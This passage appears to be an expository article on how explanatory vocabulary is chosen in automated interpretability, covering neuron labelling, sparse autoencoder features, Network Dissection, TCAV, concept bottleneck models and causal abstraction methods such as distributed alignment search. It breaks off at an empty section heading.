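# Who Chooses the Explanatory Vocabulary When Interpretability Is Automated

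## Where vocabulary enters an automated explanation

Automated interpretability is the use of software, often a second AI model, to explain what happens inside a neural network. A large language model has too many internal parts for people to examine one by one, so researchers have one program examine the evidence about a part and describe what the part does, and another program grade the description. Every such explanation uses a set of terms, called its explanatory vocabulary, and can describe only what those terms can express. The terms may come from a list somebody wrote in advance, from the variables of an algorithm a researcher has in mind, from patterns another network learned, or from ordinary English.

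In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They ran 58,645 sentences from a Wikipedia-based collection through the model and read the ones that gave the neuron its highest values. One reported talks in June 2006 about a new stadium for Everton football club. Others described a British pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940 and a contract that the band Queen signed in 2010. The researchers wrote that the neuron might respond to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that begin with a date.

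Both explanations fit those sentences, but they make different predictions. A note that opens "On 4 May" and then lists groceries should raise the neuron's value if the date explanation is right, but have little effect if the history explanation is right. A program that could choose only from topic names would have reported history, and readers of its report would not have known that dates were a possible explanation.

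### Activations, units and tests

An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one point inside it while processing an input. In the BERT experiment, this list has 768 entries, and neuron 221 is one of them. The network being studied is called the subject model, and the part being explained is called a unit. A unit can be a neuron, an attention head (a component that carries information between word positions), or a direction (a fixed weighting of all the entries in an activation).

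Much current work explains features instead. A small network called a sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of them. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature. Training doesn't name the features, so a person or an automated system has to do it afterwards.

Researchers can test whether activations carry information about a property, such as whether a noun is plural, by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use an intervention, in which they change an activation and observe how the output changes. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) combine these tests into a definition of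 representation. Activations represent a property Z if they carry information about Z, if removing that information harms the model's performance, and if inserting it into the activations for another input makes the model more likely to treat that input as having Z.

All of these tests start from a Z that somebody has already put into words. A probe and an intervention for plurality can both succeed even if the model's actual variable is something close to plurality that nobody thought to test.

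### Five points of choice

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into decomposition (splitting the network into parts), description (proposing what each part does) and validation (checking the proposal). Automation keeps those steps, and at five points a person or a program decides which terms can appear in the result. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for diagnosing failures in such pipelines, and the pipeline it examines is reasonably representative of current practice.

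| Choice point | What someone has to settle | The choice in the pipeline of Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Which parts of the subject model receive explanations | 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9b, an open Google model |
| Probe dataset | Which inputs to run through the model to see when a unit responds | Passages from a text corpus, supplied by the public feature directory Neuronpedia |
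| Candidate terms or answer format | Which words, or what form of answer, an explanation may use | A description in English |
| Explainer | Which model or procedure proposes the explanation | Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, each separately |
| Scorer | Which model or procedure grades it | Llama 3.1 70B for two scores, a numerical comparison of meanings for another |

(A probe dataset, despite the name, need not involve the classifiers called probes.)

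The choice of units limits what an explanation can describe, even though it looks purely technical. Sharkey and colleagues point out that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations seem to spread over several layers. A network's built-in components are therefore poor units of explanation, and researchers must decide how else to divide it. Some researchers instead begin with a concept and search for components that match it, so they choose the vocabulary before the unit. A readable description is also weak evidence that a unit was well chosen. Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators examine the top ten sentences for random directions in BERT, which there was no reason to think meaningful. Both annotators found a pattern for 82% of the random directions, compared with 80% of the neurons and 14% of sentence sets drawn at random.

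The probe dataset affected the explanation of neuron 221 even more. In Quora questions, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of various songs. In novels, they described characters taking a document, business card or walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Across four text collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

Features have the same problem. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, with an exact conversion between them. Features whose automatic labels named a meaning failed to respond to that meaning up to four times as often in Serbian as within English, and up to 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic as in Latin script. Neither gap is visible from the labels alone. Karne had selected features that already responded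 to English and Russian versions of a sentence, so the fourfold figure is an upper bound, but the selection does not affect the gap between the alphabets.

An answer format of short phrases narrows the vocabulary even when any English words are allowed. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined the labels that experts had written by hand for 722 features and found only 235 different ones. "Plural nouns" alone was the label for 101 features in 18 layers. Identifying one feature among 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits of information. The labels provide about 6.65 bits, which leaves a reader with the equivalent of about seven features to choose from (2 to the power 2.85). A set of k labels can provide at most log₂ k bits, however accurate each label is. McCann expects machine-written labels to repeat at least as often but did not measure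 this.

Vocabulary also enters through the explainer. Kim and colleagues observe that different explainers bring different prior assumptions and often contradict each other about the same feature. In one example from *SAEExplainer* (2026), Neuronpedia's label for feature 1943 concerned web development instructions, while a newly trained explainer's label referred to the programming language Dart and specific objects used in it. Texts written from the Neuronpedia label produced zero activation, and texts written from the Dart label produced very high values. The example comes from a demonstration of the new explainer, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

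A test can catch a wrong name, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a problem that is harder to detect. A language model may give a fluent name to words that merely tend to occur together, and a model judge that sees the same evidence may approve the name, although no person would recognise the concept.

Finally, vocabulary enters through the way the scorer grades explanations. In a detection score, the scorer uses the explanation to distinguish passages that activate the feature from passages that do not. In a fuzzing score, it uses the explanation to distinguish correctly marked words within a passage from wrongly marked ones. An explanation that names the topic but overlooks the wording can do well on detection and badly on fuzzing, so the choice of score favours one vocabulary over another. McCann adds that detection cannot reveal the problem of many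 features sharing the label "plural nouns", because two features that respond to the same texts and share a label must get the same score. He proposes making the scorer distinguish texts that activate one feature from texts that activate only a close neighbour. A label that is equally true of both then scores about one half, which is chance.

Kim and colleagues use Llama both to write explanations and to grade them. They acknowledge that a model may favour its own work, but argue that classification questions leave less room for favouritism than open-ended ratings would. A low score is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the explainer has no word for what a feature tracks or that the feature tracks nothing coherent. In DECODE, people sort out such cases and label a feature "Noisy Activation" when they can discern no pattern in its examples. They would give the same label to a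 feature whose pattern they have no concept for.

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), several standard methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends testing each finding against an explicit alternative hypothesis.

### Human concepts and machine concepts

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pictures the mismatch as two overlapping circles. H holds the concepts that humans have and M holds the concepts that a machine has, so M minus H is what only the machine has. The picture goes back to her 2022 keynote at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The keynote's abstract, *Beyond interpretability*, describes the ultimate goal as a language that would let people learn from AI.

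In a later talk, *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023), Been Kim introduced the circles with two people from different cultures. The Korean word *jeong* means a non-romantic attachment, somewhere between liking and loving, that grows only with time. A foreigner can come to understand it, given a good deal of Korean background. Her example from M minus H is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players still cannot fully generalise from it. Some of M minus H may be learnable, as *jeong* is. The term "alien concept" refers to what no one can effectively translate.

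Kim says that she and her colleagues spent years pretending that M equals H, and she links this to the failure of methods that score each pixel of an image by its importance. When researchers randomised a trained network's weights, the methods' explanations were virtually indistinguishable from those for the intact network. This is a serious failure, but it is not clear that vocabulary caused it. A method that gives the same output for a trained and a scrambled network would be useless even if machines and people shared every concept.

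The circles' neat edges may also be misleading. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect that concepts that seem to lie in the overlap would turn out to differ on careful inspection. Their example is a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI reported in 2017. Its values tracked human ratings of sentiment reasonably well, and the familiar word encouraged people to assume that the neuron matched the human concept in other ways too.

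A list of concepts can also omit ones that people already have. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) imagine a flatworlder who navigates by distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole, expecting one to grow as the other shrinks. A diver who descends into the ocean gets closer to both. The flatworlder lacks the concept of depth, but could notice that something is missing because both distances shrink together. Parisini and colleagues developed a measure of this kind of contradiction between known concepts and directions learned without labels. In 50 simulations of each world, the measure was higher for a round world than for a flat one, provided that it gave weight to directions that mattered for the task. Ordinary geometric similarity did not separate the two worlds. Depth is a human concept, and so belongs to H, even though it is missing from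 the flatworlder's list. A failure to explain something with the listed concepts is therefore not by itself evidence of a concept that people lack.

### The theory-free ideal

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that automation cannot free descriptions of a network from human concepts, because explanations are theory-laden. The best explanation depends on the concepts and expectations the interpreter starts with. Theory enters at every stage, from formulating the problem to interpreting the results, and even sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels, rest on assumptions about how networks store information. Explanations also depend on the interpreter's purposes, since someone who wants a safety guarantee needs a more detailed account than someone who wants to nudge the model's behaviour.

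Ayonrinde and Jaburi take their name for this hope, the "theory-free ideal", from the philosopher Mel Andrews. *The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews 2025), a revised version of the paper they cite, defines the ideal as the view that science should minimise or even eliminate theoretical input. Andrews does not object to the milder doctrine that theory should stay in its proper place, so that research does not assume its own conclusions. Andrews objects to the stronger view on the grounds that machine learning is a form of induction, since it extrapolates from examples to new cases. Philosophers have held since Hume that induction needs assumptions that go beyond the examples. The "no free lunch" theorems also support this view, because they show that no learning algorithm generalises better than any other on average if all possible environments are equally likely. Machine learning therefore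 cannot do without assumptions, and the choice researchers face is whether to state them.

Andrews supports this with two cases. The builders of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, put biological knowledge into its data, architecture and training objective, and it was highly successful. The contrasting case is a popular way of compressing gene-activity data into two-dimensional pictures, which its advocates present as free of human bias. When the biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter ran a known shape through this kind of procedure, they could not recover the shape from the picture, which also contained groupings absent from the original.

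One success and one failure illustrate the argument but do not prove it. A more serious limit is that the argument uses "theory" broadly. The theorems show that a learner needs some assumption, but it need not be a human concept. For example, a preference for combinations of few directions is an assumption that does not contain the idea of a plural noun. The argument therefore rules out explanations free of all theory but does not settle how much human vocabulary an explanation needs. *Machine Learning and Theory Ladenness* (2024) similarly argues that it is not enough to observe that everything is theory-laden, because theory plays different roles in building a model and in using one.

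### Removing, moving or hiding bias

Automation might remove a human bias from explanations, move it to another step, or make it harder to see. The bias moves, for example, when a researcher stops writing concept lists and a language model's habits of phrasing determine the terms instead. Andrews touches on all three possibilities in science at large. Advocates of the gene-activity pictures claim that human bias has been removed, computer simulation and statistical sampling shifted theory to new places, and the theory-free ideal hides where theory comes in.

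Interpretability researchers disagree about which outcome to aim for. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez describes a "bitter lesson" camp that wants to stop designing analyses by hand and instead scale up learned systems that discover what matters. Barez prefers explicit hypotheses, and explanations in the terms of the person who must act on them, so a doctor would hear about symptoms and biological mechanisms. This makes the use of human vocabulary deliberate and visible, but a doctor may never hear about a pattern for which medicine has no term.

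To tell the outcomes apart, researchers can change the choice at one of the five points, hold the others fixed, and see whether the explanation changes. Moving and hiding can happen together. In Karne's experiment, the labels seem to follow the languages the model saw most in training, but this isn't apparent from their wording. Removal is harder to establish because agreement among several explainers could mean either that the explainer's identity no longer matters or that they all share a bias, as Kim and colleagues concede about the consensus measure in DECODE.

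## Concept lists fixed in advance for image networks

To work out what a neuron in an image network responded to, a person could look at the images that activated it most and describe them in their own words. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated this task with a program that chose from a list of words it was given.

The list came with Broden, a set of photographs that the researchers assembled from five existing collections. In most of the photographs, people had already marked the regions that showed particular things, such as a cat or a wheel. The merged list had 1,197 concepts, each an English word for a scene, object, part, material, texture or colour. To merge the labels, the researchers had to decide what counted as a concept. They relabelled pixels that one collection called "left front cat leg" as "cat" and "leg", dropping "left" and "front", and removed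 29 words as too general, such as "machine" for a car.

### Labelling by overlap

A unit in these networks is a filter that the network applies at every position in an image, so its activations form a map. The program sets a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset. It enlarges the map to the size of the image and marks every pixel above the threshold. Call the marked pixels M, and call the pixels that people labelled with some concept L. The score for that concept is the intersection over union:

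IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The program adds up both counts over all the relevant images before dividing. A perfect match scores 1. If a unit's best score is above 0.04, the program counts it as a detector and names it after the concept with that score. This cutoff is lenient, because if M and L are the same size, they need to share only about 8% of their pixels.

Suppose that a unit responds to horizontal lines, that M covers 10,000 pixels, and that "horizontal lines" is not on the list.

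| Concept | On the list? | Pixels showing it | Pixels shared with M | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal lines | No | 12,000 | 9,000 | 13,000 | 0.69 |
| Crosswalk | Yes | 5,000 | 1,500 | 13,500 | 0.11 |
| Staircase | Yes | 8,000 | 1,200 | 16,800 | 0.07 |
| Sky | Yes | 60,000 | 1,000 | 69,000 | 0.01 |

The program labels the unit a crosswalk detector, with a score well above the cutoff, although 85% of the pixels in M show no crosswalk. It never computes the top row. A reader who sees "crosswalk, 0.11" can't tell this unit from one that does detect crosswalks, but badly.

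These numbers are invented, but Bau and colleagues report a unit that the program labelled "crosswalk" and people labelled "horizontal lines", and another that the program labelled "chequered" and people labelled "windows". They also asked raters whether the program's labels described the highlighted patches, using only units that people had already found interpretable. Raters accepted 37% of the labels in the network's first layer and 71% in its fifth, compared with 82% and 91% for labels written by people. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor first-layer result to the vocabulary, because Broden's words for colours and textures suited only a minority of the units there.

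Bau and colleagues acknowledged this limit and promised a bigger list. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the work that repeats the promise, states that the results depend on "the underlying vocabulary". A bigger list would fix the crosswalk example, but the measure of interpretability would still depend on the list. They define interpretability as alignment with human concepts and measure it by counting how many different listed concepts have a matching unit. When they replaced the 256 units of one layer with random mixtures of those units, which loses no information, the count fell by 80%. They concluded that individual units are special. In BERT, by contrast, Bolukbasi's annotators found patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons. The two studies examined different networks, but they also judged them differently,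 since people can invent a pattern while the program could only match units to concepts on its list.

Conversely, only about a quarter of the listed concepts match any unit, as *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out. It adds that overlap between a unit and a concept, like a successful probe, does not show that the network uses the unit for that concept.

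### Concepts that the user supplies

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let users bring their own concepts. Their method, TCAV, starts from a set of example images, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random images. A simple classifier learns to separate the activations that the two sets produce at some layer. The direction perpendicular to its dividing boundary, v, is the concept activation vector. For an image x with activation f(x), the sensitivity of class k to the concept is

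S(x) = ∇hₖ(f(x)) · v

where hₖ is the network's score for class k. S(x) measures how quickly the zebra score, for instance, rises as the activation moves slightly towards "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. Only the sign counts, so a tiny positive effect in every image gives a perfect score of 1.

Random images also produce a vector, so a score can be meaningless. Been Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one widely used network, this test rejected the concept "dotted" for zebras despite its high score.

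The experimenters also tested TCAV on a case where they knew the answer. They trained networks on photographs with captions, some of them wrong, written into the images, then removed the captions to see which networks had relied on the text. TCAV scores agreed closely with the results. Fifty people who saw maps of pixel importance instead correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important 52% of the time, which is about chance. This is good evidence that TCAV can compare the importance of two concepts, although the experimenters knew which two to test because they had put both into the data.

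The medical example shows how useful the right vocabulary can be. A network graded an eye disease, diabetic retinopathy, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2, and the network did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. A doctor consulted by Been Kim and colleagues said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight. But TCAV can test and reject only the concepts that a user proposes. If the network had relied on a camera artefact that nobody suspected, TCAV would have missed it, because nobody would have collected examples of it. Kim and colleagues accept that their method will not cover every human concept, and they leave automatic discovery to later work.

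### Changing the photographs

Network Dissection and TCAV both need images in which somebody has identified the concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how much the choice of images matters. They used two parts of Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), to explain the same network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

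Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels depending on whether it used the ADE20k or Pascal dataset. It labelled neuron 239 a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. A simpler method, which predicts the network's answers from the labelled concepts, explained the answer "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but by plaything and road with Pascal.

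Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether neurons such as 239 respond to both concepts, in this case pool tables and horses, but the score for the other dataset's concept was usually below the 0.04 cutoff. The labels might also have changed because the two datasets offer different words as well as different pictures, which is harder to rule out. Their TCAV experiment gives a cleaner comparison, because they trained vectors for the same 32 concepts on both datasets. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, so "rock" stood for two almost unrelated directions in the same network. Yet most of the vectors recognised their concept well on their own dataset.

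Their second finding is that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are used to explain. Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the network recognises the bed first. They trained simple classifiers for Broden's concepts on the features of a standard image network and scored them by average precision, adjusted for how rare each concept is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For a dataset of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts such as wing colour and 65.9% for the species. One method explained "bathroom" with five concepts, including toilet and shower, all of them harder to learn than "bathroom" itself.

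Some of the gap for birds may come from poor labels. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that a single non-expert labelled each attribute and had to make distinctions such as red belly versus rufous belly. But these methods have to work with noisy labels, so the problem for the explanations remains.

Finally, Ramaswamy and colleagues showed 125 online participants photographs with either 8, 16 or 32 concepts to check off, or example images and no concepts. With 8 concepts, participants spotted 71.7% of those present and took a median of 17.4 seconds per photograph. With 32, they spotted 56.8% and took 46.2 seconds. When they guessed which of four classes the network had chosen, their accuracy was about 64% regardless of the number of concepts, and 60% with example images alone. Asked how many concepts they would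 like, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64.

The recommended limit of 32 concepts rests mostly on preference, since accuracy did not fall as the number of concepts rose from 8 to 32. The limit applies to the concepts in a single explanation, so a list can be far longer if each explanation uses only a few of its entries.

### Networks that must use the list

If a network's own concepts don't match the list, one remedy is to train a network that has to use the list. Koh and colleagues popularised this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One part of the network, f, turns an image x into values for concepts that experts have chosen, such as "bone spurs present" in a knee X-ray. Another part, g, predicts the answer y from those values alone. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, write the training objective as a sum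 to minimise:

loss on the answer, g(f(x)) against y + λ × loss on the concepts, f(x) against their labels

The number λ sets how much weight the concepts get relative to the answer. A doctor who sees that the network has wrongly reported bone spurs can correct that value and get a new prediction. In Koh's experiments, such corrections substantially improved accuracy.

When the task needs information that the concept list lacks, either accuracy suffers or the model learns to encode the missing information in the concept values. For example, the difference between 0.83 and 0.87 for bone spurs might come to represent something unrelated to bone. Researchers call this leakage, and Sinha and Zhang consider it the most fundamental drawback of the approach.

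The concept values may not track the concept in the image, either. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Its evidence was maps of pixel importance, which Been Kim's experiments with randomised networks showed to be unreliable. Sinha and Zhang describe a more direct test. Other researchers masked the part of the image that contained a concept, and the models still predicted the concept.

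De Santis and colleagues tested whether the concept names mattered. They took an existing bottleneck for bird species, replaced its concepts with random words, as in "bird pizza", and had the system label the photographs and train as usual. It was nearly as accurate as an unrestricted network while using only one or two concepts per prediction. The system had linked each concept to particular species in advance and checked for it only in photographs of those species, so "bird pizza" became little more than another name for a species. When they removed that link, accuracy dropped sharply.

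### A measurable sign that the list is incomplete

A bottleneck's designer would like to know when the list is missing something. Parisini and colleagues, who imagined the flatworlder with no concept of depth, offer a test. They train a bottleneck on the listed concepts and a sparse autoencoder on the same activations, and compare the directions that the two have learned. Take two listed concepts, r and l, and one unlabelled direction, j. Let Z be the similarity between r and l, and let Sᵣ and Sₗ be the similarity of each to j, all on a scale from −1 to 1. The three are frustrated if

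sign(Z) ≠ sign(Sᵣ × Sₗ)

The flatworlder's two distances oppose each other, so Z might be −0.6, and both oppose depth, so Sᵣ and Sₗ might be −0.7 and −0.5. The product of Sᵣ and Sₗ is +0.35, which has the opposite sign to Z, so the frustration is 0.35. The score for a pair of concepts is the largest such product, in absolute value, over all the unlabelled directions, and the score for a list is the average over all pairs. The similarities give weight to a direction only if it affects the answers of a separate, unrestricted classifier, mainly in cases where its answer is uncertain.

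On 600 synthetic datasets, the score was higher when a hidden concept conflicted with the listed ones. Bottlenecks were also less accurate in those cases than when the hidden concept reinforced the list. An unrestricted classifier did equally well in both, so the task itself had not become harder. Parisini and colleagues also ran two tests on real data. The first was detecting sarcasm in 28,000 headlines, with positive and negative sentiment as the listed concepts and intensity left out. Positive and negative sentiment oppose each other, but intensity rises with both. The second was telling gulls from terns, with the wing pattern left out. In both tests, the score for the two original concepts fell when the researchers added the missing concept to the list (p = 0.0488 each time, just under the usual 0.05 threshold).

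They already had the missing concept in each case and had chosen it because it conflicted with the others. The tests show that the score responds when a known gap is filled, which is some way short of finding an unknown one. A low score is not reassuring either. In the flat version of their simulated world, the list also lacks depth, and the task also depends on it, but depth doesn't disturb the two distances and so causes no frustration. Their own formula makes the same point. Under simplifying assumptions, the best accuracy a bottleneck can reach is

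½ + (1/π) arctan √(A/B)

where A is the useful signal that the listed concepts carry and B is the useful signal that they can't carry, plus noise. A missing concept that is independent of the list adds to B and lowers accuracy without any contradiction to detect. And when the score does raise an alarm, somebody still has to work out what the direction means and name it, so the human list stays in charge.

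### Learning the concepts first and naming them afterwards

De Santis and colleagues reverse the order by starting with an ordinary trained network and extracting its features with a sparse autoencoder. They show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate a feature, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't, and it proposes a short name. GPT-4.1 then marks the concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, and they train a new bottleneck on those marks. The method produced 278 concepts for birds, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for the general image collection ImageNet.

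They compared bottlenecks at a setting where about five concepts account for 95% of each decision, which curbs leakage and is well under the limit of 32.

| Task | Original network | Best earlier bottleneck tested | New bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 76.67% | 69.12% | 73.70% |
| 7 kinds of skin lesion | 79.37% | 64.55% | 72.75% |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 76.15% | 62.20% | 72.18% |

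The earlier systems mostly used concepts that a language model had suggested without reference to the network. For skin lesions, these included "warm to the touch", which no photograph can show. Starting from the network's own features evidently helps. Real concept names also did better than random words when each decision used three to five concepts, but random words did about as well when each used ten or more, so leakage had returned.

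GPT-4.1 supplies English concept names at the end of this process, replacing the human list at the start. De Santis and colleagues treat a name as only a hypothesis about a feature, so they train a new layer instead of using the features directly. The bottleneck therefore learns whatever GPT-4.1 marks under that name. If a feature tracks something with no good English name, the nearest nameable thing replaces it, which may account for some of the remaining accuracy gap in the table. The marking is also imperfect. In a check on birds, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human labels 69% of the time when given 25 photographs at once, as in the main experiments, and 74% when given them one at a time. People still tune the autoencoder for each dataset and inspect its features to see whether they look interpretable.

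### A library of 33,000 concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* returns to a concept list fixed in advance, but for text and on a much larger scale. Guide Labs built the list, called Atlas, to train Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept bottleneck. A Mistral language model attached about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages. Software grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 that the Mistral model rated as incoherent. The Mistral model named the rest, and several rounds of merging reduced them to 33,732 entries.

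People designed the forms that the Mistral model filled in to produce that list. The form for web text had fields for topic, purpose, tone and minor details, and the one for mathematics had fields such as proof technique. The developers accept that later steps can't recover a concept that the tagging misses. About 126 of the entries come from short fixed lists that the developers wrote themselves for tone, demographic references and alignment-related matters.

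The developers applied the Library of Congress Classification, a scheme for arranging books by subject, only after the concepts had been named, so it played no part in choosing them. They placed the concepts under about 2,600 of its 6,517 headings, and 38% of the concepts fell under science. They attribute this share to the mix of texts they used. They also used the scheme to draw a sample of 100 concepts from across all subjects for checking.

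Nine people saw only the words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept. The measure is P(word given concept) / P(word), so a word that is twenty times as frequent in those passages as elsewhere scores about 20. Each person named the set of words and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They rated the words recognisable in 55% of responses, borderline in 27%, and incoherent in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, eight people then rated candidate names from 1 to 5 without knowing their source. Atlas names averaged 3.98, names that people had written 3.50, names of other concepts with similar meanings 2.72, and names from nearby library headings 2.08.

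The people who wrote names worked from the same words the raters saw, while the Mistral model worked from tags, so the comparison did not favour the model. But the study covered only 34 concepts, about 0.1% of the library. It also tested whether an English name suits a set of English words, and it could not have revealed a concept missing from the library.

Steerling-8B makes some provision for information that the Atlas concepts can't express. Its bottleneck splits each internal state into a part built from those concepts, a part built from a much larger number of unnamed concepts that the model learns in training, and a remainder. The score for each possible output word is the exact sum of the contributions from all three, so researchers can measure how much of a prediction the named concepts account for. They have to find out separately what the unnamed concepts stand for.

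## Algorithms written in human variables

Steerling-8B's concepts mostly describe what a text is about. To explain how a network gets from its inputs to an answer, researchers need a different vocabulary. They write a small algorithm with named variables, then search the network for parts that play the role of each variable. This approach is based on the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out in general form. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing one of its variables has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network.

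*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the idea with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. A person might add the first two and then the third, so the hypothesis is that the network computes an intermediate variable S = a + b and then outputs S + c. Someone has to think of S before the search for it in the network can start.

### Swapping a variable's value

Researchers test such a hypothesis with an interchange intervention. They run the network on two inputs, a base and a source. They then run the base again, but replace the activations that supposedly hold S with the ones from the source run, and let the network finish. They make the same swap in the algorithm. The test succeeds if the network and the algorithm give the same output. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the success rate:

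IIA = swaps where the two outputs agree / swaps tried

Suppose the base is 2 + 3 + 4 and the source is 5 + 1 + 9. Several algorithms add three numbers correctly, but they predict different results for the swap.

| Intermediate variable | Value in the source | Rest of the calculation, using the base | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = a + b | 6 | S + 4 | 10 |
| T = b + c | 10 | 2 + T | 12 |
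| U = a + c | 14 | U + 3 | 17 |
| W = a + b + c | 15 | none | 15 |

Without a swap, all four algorithms give the same answer on every input, including 9 for the base and 15 for the source. Ordinary testing therefore can't tell them apart, but a swap can if the numbers are well chosen. With a base of 1 + 2 + 3 and a source of 4 + 5 + 6, for example, S and T both predict 12, so that swap can't distinguish them. A network could also add by storing the largest number and the sum of the other two, which the table doesn't include.

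Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, compared these algorithms on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model that they had trained further to add three numbers, a, b and c, each from 1 to 10. They could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, a + b fitted better than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can use a, but not c, when it processes b. None of the partial sums fitted perfectly. The total had a perfect IIA at every layer, but Pîslar and colleagues call this algorithm trivial because it describes no intermediate step.

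An IIA of 70% is also hard to interpret, because the algorithm might be mostly right or might be a misleading description that happens to predict many of the swaps. Pîslar and colleagues respond by letting different algorithms cover different inputs. On a second task, working out the truth of logical expressions, no single non-trivial algorithm reached perfect IIA on more than about half of the 64 inputs, while one combination of two algorithms covered 75% and another covered 88%. Some of this gain was inevitable, since their procedure gives each algorithm the inputs on which it does well. The researchers also still wrote the candidate algorithms themselves.

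### What distributed alignment search automates

Early versions of the method tried one group of neurons after another and assumed that each variable had its own group. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows how this assumption can fail even in a network with two hidden neurons. The network computes whether both of its inputs are true (1) by checking whether the neurons' values add up to more than 1.8. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron's value depends on both inputs.

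For the base (0, 1), the neurons have the values −0.34 and 0.94. For the source (1, 1), the first neuron's value is 0.60. Copying that value into the base run gives a sum of 1.54, so the network outputs "false", but the algorithm outputs "true" when its first variable is changed to true. This mismatch makes the obvious hypothesis about the network seem wrong. However, every swap succeeds if the researchers undo the rotation before the swap and restore it afterwards.

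Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns the rotation. Let h_b and h_s be the activations for the base and the source, and let R be a matrix whose k rows are perpendicular directions of length 1. The swap produces a new activation:

h_new = h_b + Rᵀ(R h_s − R h_b)

R reads k coordinates from each activation, and Rᵀ writes the difference between them back into the base. The base stays the same outside those k directions. The program adjusts R step by step to bring the network's output after the swap closer to the algorithm's, while the network and the algorithm stay fixed.

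DAS thus automates the search for the directions within a layer that best play a variable's role. The researcher still defines the variables by writing the algorithm, runs it to produce the expected answers, and chooses which layers to search and the number of directions, k. A later version, presented in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns k. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as testing whether an activation splits into one part for each variable of a given algorithm, plus a remainder that has no effect on behaviour.

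In their first experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to compare two pairs of objects. It had to answer "true" if both pairs matched or neither did, so A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D are true, while A, B, C, C is false. They tested three algorithms that solve this task. An algorithm that computes whether each pair matches reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer. In the same layer, one that computes this only for the left pair reached 90%, and one that copies the first object reached 52%, about chance. Testing groups of neurons one by one had given the best algorithm only 60%.

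Their second experiment shows how a variable can pass the test under a misleading name. They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". An algorithm with a variable for whether the first word entails the second reached an IIA of 100%. But when they searched within the directions they had found, they could split them almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. The directions stored the two words rather than whether one entails the other. The perfect score did not reveal this, and they discovered it only because they thought of word identity as an alternative. The variables for matching pairs did not split in the same way.

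### The non-linear representation dilemma

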